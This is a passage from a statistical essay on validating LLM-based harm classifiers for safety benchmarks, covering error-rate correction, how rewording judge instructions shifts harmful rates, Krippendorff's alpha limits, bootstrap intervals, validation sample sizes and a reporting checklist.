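The shared correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence, and its estimate was further from the truth than the one from the raw labels. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. PPI++ was the only method here that ranked the right model first, but it greatly overstated that model's lead.

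Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each tested model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates between models, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

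Exam grading is a different task from harm labelling, and many harm classifiers have a higher *J* than these judges. But when harm is rare, a small difference in error rates between the validation set and the new outputs can distort the corrected estimate even at a high *J*. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both sets, but its specificity is 0.95 on the validation set and 0.93 on a new model's outputs. If 1% of the new outputs are harmful, the classifier flags 7.8% of them. Correcting that figure with the validation specificity gives an estimated harm rate of 3.3%, more than three times the true rate.

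There is evidence that harm classifiers' error rates vary between tested models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared two classifiers with human labels on outputs from five models. GPT-4.1-mini agreed especially poorly with the human labels for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. For those models, two newer classifiers gave attack success rates about 30% apart. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports separate error rates for each harm domain and each tested model, which is better than publishing one overall figure.

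Checking whether old error rates still apply takes many labels. Researchers need about 185 human-labelled harmless outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, even if they know the old specificity exactly. In the earlier example, labelling 200 randomly chosen outputs was enough for PPI++ to estimate the new harmful rate to within about 3 percentage points. For a benchmark's most important comparisons, it is therefore usually better to label a random sample of each tested model's outputs and estimate each harmful rate afresh.

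## When rewording the classifier's instructions changes the verdict

A harm classifier's verdict can change with the style of the output and with the phrasing of the classifier's instructions. Two teams may apply the same classifier and definition of harm to the same outputs, yet publish different harmful rates if they word the instructions differently. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, phrased the instructions in 12 ways, and the harmful rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

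### Twelve wordings of one definition

Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench behaviours. A single classifier, Claude Sonnet 4-6, labelled every response under all 12 wordings of the instructions, giving about 28,800 verdicts. Every wording defined a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour, and harmless if it refuses, redirects or stays general.

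The twelve wordings differed in two planned ways. Six told the classifier to break a response into claims and assess each one, while six asked for one overall judgement. Half of each group also gave the classifier a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator. Each of the four combinations had three versions that differed only in phrasing. For example, one version reads "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and another reads "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% under the first and 35.1% under the second.

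| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap between versions of one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The phrasing of the instructions affected the average harmful rate more than the planned changes did. Across the six models, the rate averaged 13.6% when the instructions asked for an overall judgement and 10.7% when they asked about separate claims. It averaged 12.9% without a persona and 11.4% with one. The first, second and third wordings averaged 11.0%, 8.4% and 17.0%.

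The third version was the strictest in all four combinations for every tested model except MiniMax M2. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may be a reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation because the third versions without a persona were stricter too. The cause may be in the accompanying user messages, which the paper's appendix only summarises, though it prints the system prompts.

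Most of the variation came from copyright, which accounted for 100 of the 400 behaviours. Its harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most variable category. Harassment did not vary because the classifier never flagged a harassment response. These figures imply the average harmful rate would have varied by no more than about 3.5 points without copyright. This estimate is rough because the paper's category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, while its results by model imply 12.2%. The copyright verdicts may have depended mostly on the phrasing because the shared definition refers to actionable information, which is hard to apply to a request for copyrighted text.

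DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every wording, but the order of models with similar rates was less stable. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.89 across pairs of wordings. When Zhang resampled the behaviours, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 changed places between wordings in 83.6% of the samples. This is less serious than it sounds, because any disagreement among the 12 wordings counted as a reversal, and two models with nearly equal rates would often disagree in order under at least one wording.

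Cohen's kappa averaged 0.62 over the 66 pairs of wordings. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the wordings among three classifier models, and the average fell to 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4-6 flagged 7.9% of responses, MiniMax M2 8.6% and GLM-5 14.2%, but GLM-5 had received all the third versions, which were the strict ones. Given the same wordings, Claude Sonnet 4-6 was the strictest of the three. In the main experiment, it flagged 17.0% of responses under GLM-5's wordings and 11.6% under MiniMax M2's.

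Zhang excluded the 4.6% of classifier replies that were unreadable. The paper's check on this choice appears to use data from the second experiment, since its starting figures match that experiment's. But even if 5% of replies were unreadable under both of DeepSeek V3's extreme wordings, and all the missing verdicts went against the observed difference, a gap of about 18 points would remain.

No person labelled the responses, which is the larger limitation. Zhang therefore concludes that benchmarks are under-specified, but does not say which wording is closest to the intended standard.

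### How unequal strictness limits agreement

Take DeepSeek V3's two extreme wordings, and suppose that the classifier flags every response under the strict one that it flags under the lenient one. For every 1,000 responses, the table would be:

| | Lenient: harmful | Lenient: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful | 133 | 242 | 375 |
| Strict: harmless | 0 | 625 | 625 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

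Percent agreement is (133 + 625) / 1,000, or 75.8%. The average share of harmful labels is 25.4%, so

α = 1 − 0.242 / (2 × 0.254 × 0.746) = 0.36

and kappa is 0.41. These are the highest values possible for such rates. If the classifier flags 242 more responses under one wording than under the other, the two sets of labels must differ on at least 242 responses. For harmful rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ with average *p*, the highest possible alpha in a large sample is

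1 − |*q*₁ − *q*₂| / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

This ceiling helps explain the kappa of 0.62. I used the average harmful rate under each wording to calculate the highest possible kappa for each of the 66 pairs, and the mean was about 0.76. If Zhang pooled the responses of all six models, unequal strictness accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.38 gap between the observed kappa and 1, and the rest came from the classifier sorting responses differently under different wordings.

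Two wordings can each agree better with human raters than with each other. Suppose human raters label 250 of the 1,000 responses harmful. The classifier correctly flags 128 of them under the lenient wording and 240 under the strict one, and wrongly flags 5 and 135 others, respectively. Alpha with the human labels is then 0.59 for the lenient wording and 0.66 for the strict one, but only 0.36 between the two wordings. Correcting each wording's harmful rate for its own sensitivity and specificity, as in the previous section, brings both rates back to 25%.

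Without human labels, there is no such remedy. Taking the ratio or difference of two tested models' rates doesn't cancel a change in the classifier's strictness, because the change affects some models' rates more than others. DeepSeek V3's lowest and highest rates differed by 24 points and GPT-4.1's by only 2, probably because DeepSeek V3 gave more borderline responses.

### Telling a stricter wording from inconsistent sorting

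The table of paired verdicts shows which problem a rewording has caused. Here are two rewordings, each compared with the original instructions on 400 responses:

| | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under both wordings | 58 | 38 |
| Flagged only under the original | 2 | 22 |
| Flagged only under the rewording | 42 | 22 |
| Flagged under neither | 298 | 318 |
| Harmful rate, original and reworded | 15% and 25% | 15% and 15% |
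| Percent agreement | 89% | 89% |
| Alpha | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Highest possible alpha | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Each rewording changes 44 verdicts. Under A, 42 responses become harmful and 2 become harmless. The net increase of 40 reflects greater strictness, and the other 4 changes are inconsistent sorting. Under B, 22 become harmful and 22 become harmless, so all 44 changes are inconsistent sorting. B leaves the harmful rate unchanged, so comparing only the rates would suggest it had no effect.

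McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether the harmful rates differ by more than chance. With *b* responses flagged only under one wording and *c* only under the other, it calculates

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Rewording A gives 40² / 44 = 36.4, and rewording B gives 0. When several responses answer the same request, researchers should resample whole requests instead.

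After a result like A, researchers need to decide where to draw the line between harmful and harmless responses and state it more precisely. After a result like B, they should read the 44 disputed responses for a pattern, such as a kind of response that the definition does not cover.

A classifier can give different verdicts on the same item even when its instructions stay the same. To separate this noise from the effect of rewording, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 LLM judges each item four times, twice under each of two wordings, and compared agreement between wordings with agreement between identical runs. On a yes-or-no question about whether a statement is true, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the noise. On a 1–5 rating of a summary's coherence, the reduction was 18.1 points, or 7.4 when the researchers grouped the ratings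 into high and low. A harmful-or-harmless label should therefore be more stable than a severity score, though none of the study's four tasks involved harm.

Subtracting a judge's agreement across wordings from its agreement between identical runs can mislead when the judge is very noisy. One DeepSeek model agreed with itself on only 63.0% of coherence ratings between identical runs and 62.8% across wordings. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, even though the model's ratings are unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results when agreement between identical runs is below 90%.

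*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied classifiers that label the behaviour of AI agents as safe or unsafe. Three annotators certified that certain rewrites of the safety policy kept its meaning, including its scope, exceptions and threshold. Across four small commercial models, these rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise between identical runs. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on three of the four models.

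Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The smallest effect of a meaningful change was more than three times the largest effect of a meaningless one, although the researchers describe the classifiers' responses to the two as comparable in strength. The classifiers followed the policy but were also somewhat sensitive to its layout.

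Worryingly, 18% to 43% of all the changes in verdict occurred on clear cases, under rewrites that kept the meaning. The researchers made half of their main sample ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the benchmark it came from, so clear cases would probably make up a larger share of the changes in ordinary use. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond its own noise under equivalent rewrites, so results for weaker classifiers may overstate the problem for the best ones.

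### Whether a reworded prompt is a new rater

Alpha is meant for different raters following the same instructions. When we reword a classifier's instructions, the rater stays the same and the instructions change. Alpha calculated across wordings therefore measures how much the labels depend on phrasing that should not matter, but it cannot show that people would give the same labels.

One could reply that instructions with the same meaning are effectively common instructions, so each wording can stand in for a rater. This assumes that the wordings mean the same thing, which researchers have checked with varying care. Weng and colleagues had annotators compare the policies on six specific points. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked people whether pairs of wordings required the same task. The average score was 76 out of 100, so some pairs may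 have differed in meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked the structure of their 40 pairs automatically but had nobody judge whether the meanings matched.

The reply fails even if the meanings are identical, because one model still produces all the verdicts and its blind spots carry over from one wording to the next. *Prompt Stability Scoring*, a set of slides on one of the methods below, says that rewording is only "(sort of)" like using another coder.

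Treating wordings as raters would also make a combined alpha an even worse measure of how well the classifier agrees with people. Three people and 12 wordings make 105 pairs of raters, of which 66 compare the classifier with itself and only 36 compare it with a person.

When two wordings lead the classifier to opposite verdicts on the same response, one verdict must be wrong by any single standard. DeepSeek V3's error rates under its two extreme wordings must therefore add up to at least 24.2%, and at least one of those rates must be 12% or more. Agreement between wordings doesn't establish a minimum error rate, because both verdicts can be wrong.

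### Two measures of stability across wordings

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, calculate alpha in two ways. Their Prompt Stability Score within a prompt is alpha across 30 runs of identical instructions. The score across prompts is alpha across rewordings that a paraphrasing program generates. Raising the program's temperature, which controls how freely it rewrites, moves the rewordings further from the original, so researchers can see whether the labels stay consistent under close paraphrases and become inconsistent only when the instructions are garbled. The part of the prompt that specifies the answer format stays the same throughout.

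The published results come from GPT-3.5, so they are now mainly of historical interest. On 12 labelling tasks, such as inferring a US senator's party from a tweet, alpha between repeated runs of the same prompt was mostly above 0.8. Alpha across reworded prompts generally fell as the wording moved further from the original, and on some tasks it fell quickly even for close paraphrases. A GPT-4o model was more stable on most of the four least stable combinations of data and task, but it was about as unstable as GPT-3.5 when predicting a person's vote from a short profile with no political information.

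On one dataset, the model often answered in a sentence instead of a number, and the score looked very low until the researchers removed those replies. The full set of analyses cost about $158, but a 2% sample cost about $3 and still showed the basic trends for most datasets.

Barrie and colleagues recommend investigating any score below 0.8. When harm is rare, a low score may also reflect alpha's dependence on prevalence. A model can be consistently wrong, as they acknowledge elsewhere, so they are too generous in saying that high stability suggests the labels measure what they should.

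*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Inter-Prompt Reliability, which is percent agreement averaged over all pairs of wordings and reported with the standard deviation across pairs. Percent agreement is not corrected for chance, so this measure is a poor guide when one label is rare.

Liu wrote 20 wordings for each of two tasks and ran them on GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model. The first task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they expect, such as a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and average agreement between wordings was 0.71. The second task was to grade 1,200 political statements on a six-point scale of truthfulness. Results varied much less on this task, and Liu concludes that the model's factual knowledge makes it less sensitive to phrasing.

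The evidence for that conclusion is weak. On the second task, the main measure gave partial credit for near misses, and two raters who picked grades at random would score 0.61 on it. When only identical grades counted, agreement between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. The small standard deviation means only that most pairs disagreed about equally often.

### How much rewording changes human labels

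It would be unfair to expect a classifier to be perfectly stable if people are not. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that people answered repeated items inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. So if 25% of human labels changed after a rewording, the rewording might have had no effect.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested how people and five open LLMs responded to the same changes of instruction on two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one instruction per task. Each LLM answered 100 times. The researchers then used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the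 distribution of answers under each variant was from that under the basic instruction.

The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the LLMs, but most of the human figure is probably noise, so the gap is weak evidence that people are more sensitive. Ten answers give a much noisier distribution than 100, and human divergence was nearly the same for every variant, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation for the LLMs was 0.14, as they reacted strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others.

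People did respond to some changes. A chi-squared test found significant effects for five of the nine variants on offensiveness and three of the nine on emotion. Changing the set of labels had the largest effect in both tasks, and adding definitions changed the offensiveness ratings. Reversing the order of the labels also affected people on the offensiveness task, and misspelt labels affected them on the emotion task, even though the paper describes people as more robust than LLMs to both kinds of change. The variant closest to a plain rewording changed only a conjunction and had no significant effect on people in either task. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* also found that crowd workers who marked the important words in a text chose quite different words depending on their instructions, especially when only some instructions included examples.

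To test plain rewording on people, Subasic and colleagues had ten freelancers rate 650 items for qualities such as correctness, using the same reworded instructions as the LLMs. Fleiss's kappa across wordings was 0.80 for the freelancers and averaged 0.40 for five LLMs. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper also reports an alpha of 0.63 for the freelancers, and the two coefficients are usually almost equal. Some freelancers may also have remembered their earlier rating when an item reappeared under another wording.

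How stable a classifier's verdicts should be therefore depends on what changed in the instructions. If a new version adds a definition or replaces the labels, people change their answers too, and researchers should validate it as a new instrument. If only the phrasing changed, the classifier should be about as stable as people who read the same two versions. To test this for harm labels, researchers could assign people to wordings at random, give a second group one of the same wordings to measure noise, and compare the disagreement beyond that noise with the classifier's. None of these studies did that. Even if people were as sensitive to phrasing as the classifier, the benchmark would still have a problem, because a harmful rate that depends on phrasing is hard to reproduce whoever assigns the labels.

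### Choosing a wording and reporting the spread

The following procedure keeps researchers from picking a convenient wording by accident or on purpose.

1. Fix the wordings before looking at any results. Keep the definition, the labels and the answer format the same, and ask people outside the project whether the wordings would lead them to the same decisions.
2. Run every wording on the same outputs, and run at least one of them twice to measure the classifier's own noise.
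3. Have people label a random sample of those outputs without seeing the verdicts. Calculate alpha, sensitivity and specificity separately for each wording.
4. Choose a wording on one part of the human-labelled sample, and measure its agreement with people on the other part.
5. Report the harmful rate under every wording, and the range of the differences between tested models.

For the first step, Barrie and colleagues favour automatic paraphrases because they leave researchers less room to keep only the wordings that perform well. Someone should still read the paraphrases, since the program can drop a word that matters. Changes of format should be tested in a separate experiment. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs on toxicity and three other tasks, and found that asking for an explanation could greatly change how often a model used each label.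 Asking for numerical scores instead of labels reduced every model's accuracy.

For step 3, the Bamberg study supports giving people and the classifier the same instructions. People's and LLMs' answers tended to be more alike when both had the same version, particularly when that version changed the labels or added definitions. If the wording of the human guidelines is also in doubt, researchers can divide the raters among two or three of the wordings.

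A single stability figure for all outputs can hide where verdicts change. A rewording that changes only 2% of all verdicts may still change half of those on harmful outputs. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines *sensitivity* as how much predictions change across rewordings, which can be measured without reference labels. It defines *consistency* by how much predictions vary among items of the same true class. For harm labels, consistency suggests counting changed verdicts separately for outputs that people labelled harmful and those they labelled harmless.

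Step 4 matters more as the number of wordings grows. If 12 wordings would each agree with people on 90% of outputs in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 95% on average on a sample of 100, through luck alone. Wordings of one classifier share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but scoring the chosen wording on a second sample removes it.

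Step 5 uses differences between models because each model's own range can make a comparison look less certain than it is. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 10.1 to 32.3 points higher than GPT-4.1's, so rewording changed the size of the gap but not the ranking. GLM-5's rate ranged from 1.8 points below Claude Sonnet 4-6's to 7.2 points above it, so their order is uncertain.

A range across wordings is not a confidence interval, because the wordings are not a random sample of everything a researcher might have written, and adding more can widen the range but never narrow it. Researchers should therefore report the number of wordings along with the range. They should also report which wordings agreed well with human raters. If the wording that gives 13.3% misses half of the harm and the one that gives 37.5% misses very little, the lower figure mostly reflects a known error, and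 presenting the two as equally plausible would be misleading.

### Voting across wordings

Another option is to run several wordings and take the majority verdict. In Liu's question-sorting task, agreement between two sets of labels rose from 0.71 when each set came from a single wording to about 0.95 when each came from a vote of ten, and average accuracy rose by about 9%. If both groups of ten were drawn at random from the same 20 wordings, they would share five on average, which may explain part of the gain in agreement.

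How much a majority vote across wordings helps depends on why their verdicts differ. The vote cancels many independent mistakes, as it does among human raters, but when five wordings differ only in strictness, it gives the same verdicts as the third-strictest wording alone.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rates show how arbitrary the result of a vote can be. If each stricter wording flags everything the more lenient ones flag, a vote among the three claim-by-claim versions with a persona gives 15.3%, while a vote among any three of the strict third versions gives at least 35%. With all 12 wordings, the result is 23.0% if a tie counts as harmless and 29.0% if it counts as harmful. Voting would make the rate more reproducible, but only for people who used the same wordings and the same rule for ties.

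Votes across different wordings of the instructions all come from one model, so the effective number of judges may be little more than one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a vote across different LLMs raised alpha with individual people by an average of 0.07. A vote across wordings with a single model would probably raise it less.

Subasic and colleagues report larger gains, but their best method partly avoids the hard cases. On three datasets with graded scores, they kept a score only if more than half of the five wordings agreed on it. The kept scores correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for a plain average of all five scores. Only about 59% of items in their graded-score experiments reached such a majority. When they used the average for the remaining items, the method beat the plain average on one dataset and did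 worse on the other two.

With two labels and five wordings there is always a majority, so no items are dropped, but there is also less to gain from voting. In the same study, the original wording matched the majority on 94.7% of items in the yes-or-no tasks. Using five wordings requires five times as many classifier runs, and for a harm classifier the money for the extra runs may be better spent on human labels. If researchers use a vote, they should test it as they would a panel of classifiers, and publish the rates under each wording, because the vote's result doesn't show how much those rates differed.

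## Setting a threshold and reporting the result

Researchers who report an alpha of 0.75 usually also say whether it is high enough, and they tend to use one of two conventions. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.800 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards. The other convention comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" by Landis and Koch's convention but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's.

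### Where the cut-offs come from

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the 0.8 threshold to a comment in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. The comment applied only if the disagreement was random noise, because patterned disagreement could strengthen a correlation by accident. Safety benchmarks mostly count one label instead of correlating two, so this reason for 0.8 does not apply to them.

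Landis and Koch's bands have even less justification. They called the divisions arbitrary and offered them to help discuss one example. James notes that the bands are not universally accepted and reports a proposal to replace fixed cut-offs with benchmarks obtained by repeating the labelling.

Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule in a simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, had simulated coders mislabel some of them, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the resulting labels. They scored the network on the other 1,000 items against the coders' labels, as researchers normally do, and against the correct ones. When the coders made random mistakes, the network did not learn them and scored higher against the correct labels than against the coders' labels, even at a low kappa. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy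 measured against the coders' labels could be too high. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the items' features predicted the labels very strongly, and could happen even above 0.8 when the features predicted the labels weakly.

Developers who tune a classifier's instructions on labels from people who overuse "harmful" face the same risk. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether two coders' labels are related on the items they disagree on. That test is useless for harm labels because, when there are only two labels, coders who disagree have always chosen opposite ones. Researchers can instead compare the number of misses and false alarms and check which kinds of output produce them.

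### From an acceptable error to a threshold

Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, derived a threshold from how much error they could accept. Three experts had timed a person moving blocks in a video, and their averaged times formed a reference set of 300 measurements. The researchers simulated 49 kinds of evaluator with different amounts of systematic and random error, 100 times each. For each one, they calculated both its alpha against the reference set and its error in the total time of the 50 measurements from the fastest part of the task.

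Keeping that error to 12% or less required an alpha of 0.985. The curve fitted to the simulation results implies that an alpha of 0.80 would permit an error of about 50%, although this is outside the simulated range. Random errors largely cancelled out in the total, so the remaining error came mainly from evaluators who were consistently early or late.

The figure of 0.985 applies only to that timing task, but the approach also works for harm labels, and no simulation is necessary. Rearranging the previous section's formula for the highest possible alpha gives the largest error in the harmful rate that a given alpha allows:

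(1 − α) × 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average of the classifier's harmful rate and the true one. At an alpha of 0.80, the possible errors are:

| True harmful rate | Rates the classifier could report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 10% | 6.9% to 14.3% |
| 2% | 1.3% to 3.0% |

If the true rate is 10% and the benchmark's measured rate must be within one percentage point of it, alpha has to be about 0.95 to guarantee that accuracy. A lower alpha may be enough if the label table shows that misses and false alarms nearly cancel, but they may not cancel for the next model tested.

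### Intervals for alpha

Alpha is estimated from a sample, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. Nobody has a formula for its sampling distribution, so Hayes and Krippendorff use a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. In their newspaper example, the observers produced 239 pairs of ratings. The software draws 239 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and calculates alpha. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting alphas form the interval.

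Alpha was 0.760, with an interval of 0.708 to 0.808. The software also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a required minimum, using the share of the 10,000 results that fall below it. The probability was 0.947 for a minimum of 0.80 and 0.0125 for a minimum of 0.70. The true alpha is therefore very probably below 0.80, even though the interval includes that value.

These figures are likely to understate the uncertainty. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested Krippendorff's resampling method on simulated samples of 100 items and found that its 95% intervals typically contained the true alpha only about 60% of the time. The method draws pairs of ratings as if they were unrelated, even when they concern the same item, and it keeps expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues recommend drawing whole items with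 all their labels and recalculating alpha in full each time. Across 81 simulated scenarios, the intervals from this approach contained the true alpha close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items.

They did not test samples in which one label dominates, so their result is less reassuring for rare harms. If both raters flag the same three of 100 outputs and nothing else, about 5% of resamples will contain none of the three, leaving alpha undefined. Researchers should report how often this happens.

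Small samples give wide intervals. For the 100 responses used earlier to calculate the coefficients, alpha was 0.623, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.86 based on a large-sample approximation. This interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a poor classifier or a good one.

### Why beating chance is the wrong test

Some papers report that agreement was significantly better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this irrelevant because data are trustworthy only if their reliability is close to perfect. For them, the question is how much unreliability the analysis can tolerate.

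Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a classifier flags 100 outputs, of which 19 are harmful. Alpha is 0.10, which is significantly above chance (p ≈ 0.002), even though the classifier misses 81% of the harmful outputs. With enough outputs, almost any classifier that flags harmful outputs even slightly more often than harmless ones will score significantly above chance.

A better test is whether the lower limit of the interval meets the requirement. If a study requires an alpha of 0.80, the lower limit should be at least 0.80, which in practice requires an estimate well above 0.80 or a very large sample.

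### Resampling outputs that share a prompt

The bootstrap assumes that the units it draws are independent, but a classifier's errors on responses to the same request are often related. The remedy is to draw whole requests:

1. List the requests in the human-labelled sample.
2. Draw the same number of requests at random, allowing repeats.
3. Keep every response to each request drawn, from every tested model, with all its labels.
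4. Calculate alpha, sensitivity and the other measures from the result.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of each measure.

If there are 400 responses, ten to each of 40 requests, and the classifier's errors on responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of judges gives 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 108. The 400 responses then carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the interval should be nearly twice as wide as one that treats all 400 as independent.

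Adding more responses to the same requests helps little. With very few requests, such as the 15 behind the MLCommons validation set, even this bootstrap is unreliable.

### How many harmful outputs the sample needs

Only harmful outputs provide evidence about sensitivity. A classifier that catches 8 of 10 harmful outputs has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Labelling thousands more harmless outputs would not change that interval.

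| Harmful outputs caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence too. Catching 10 of 10 harmful outputs shows only that sensitivity is above about 72%, and raising the lower limit to 90% takes 35 of 35. These intervals assume independent outputs, so they are too narrow if several harmful outputs answer the same request.

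Rules of thumb for benchmark size are a poor guide to the size of a validation sample. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 10% of responses are harmful, labelling one response to each of 50 prompts would yield only about five harmful outputs.

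### Matching the requirement to the use

Reidsma and Carletta report that Krippendorff advises testing reliability for the distinctions that matter and checking how unreliable data would affect the conclusions. For harm classifiers, this means setting a different reliability requirement for each use.

| Use | Error that matters most | Figure that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking tested models | Error rates that differ between the models | The difference between the models' harmful rates, with an interval that allows for each model's own error rates |
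| Estimating a harmful rate | Misses and false alarms that do not cancel | The interval around the corrected rate |
| Screening individual outputs | Misses, or false alarms if each flag is costly | The lower limit for sensitivity, and precision at the prevalence where the classifier will run |

Alpha alone cannot show whether a classifier ranks models correctly. Suppose two models each produce harmful outputs 10% of the time. One classifier catches half the harm from each model and raises no false alarms. Its measured harm rate is 5% for both, so it correctly shows no difference between them. A second classifier catches 90% of the harm from each, but wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless outputs and 10% of the second's. Its measured rates are 13.5% and 18%, which falsely suggests that the second model is more harmful. Alpha is nearly the same for both classifiers, at 0.64 for the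 first and 0.65 for the second.

Unless researchers correct for its misses, the first classifier would be a bad choice for estimating the rate of harmful content, because its estimate would be half the true rate. The requirement for this use should be a margin of error. A team that needs to know the rate to within two percentage points should keep labelling until the interval around the corrected rate is that narrow, whatever the value of alpha.

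Screening is the most demanding use, because errors on different outputs cannot cancel out. If a company uses a classifier to block harmful outputs and it caught eight of ten in testing, the confidence interval is wide enough that the classifier could be missing half of all harmful outputs. A sensitivity target is also meaningless without a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that flags everything would meet it. IMDA says its testing toolkit pairs one safety benchmark with a Llama Guard classifier because that classifier missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives. That is a sensible reason to choose a screening tool, but people who use a benchmark to report a violation rate also need to know how often the classifier flags acceptable responses.

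Alpha among the human raters measures how consistently they apply the written definition of harm. If they apply it inconsistently, the definition needs work before anyone sets a requirement for the classifier.

### What to report

Readers can judge a classifier for their own purpose if the report includes the following:

1. **Purpose and requirement.** The use the labels are for, the figure that decides, the minimum, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the results.
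2. **Labels and sampling.** The definition of each label, how the researchers chose the outputs, how many requests and tested models they came from, and who labelled them.
3. **Instructions.** The full text that the people and the classifier received, including any user message that accompanied the system prompt.
4. **Classifier.** The exact model version, provider, settings and dates of use, and how the researchers combined repeated runs.
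5. **Label table.** The four counts for the classifier against the reference labels, with sampling weights if the sample was enriched.
6. **Agreement.** The coefficient among the people and the coefficient between the classifier and individual people, each with an interval and the unit of resampling.
7. **Breakdowns.** The same counts for each harm category and tested model.
8. **Missing verdicts.** The number of refusals and unreadable answers for each tested model, and how the harmful rate treats them.
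9. **Harmful rate.** The raw rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the range across wordings.

Official guidance covers part of this list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends validating LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, keeping the judges' logs, prompts and model versions, and reporting uncertainty. It suggests calculating agreement between several judges but names no minimum. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes red-team testing, so its advice can be applied to harm benchmarks but was not written for them. It builds on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST opened for comment until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark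 Evaluations*.

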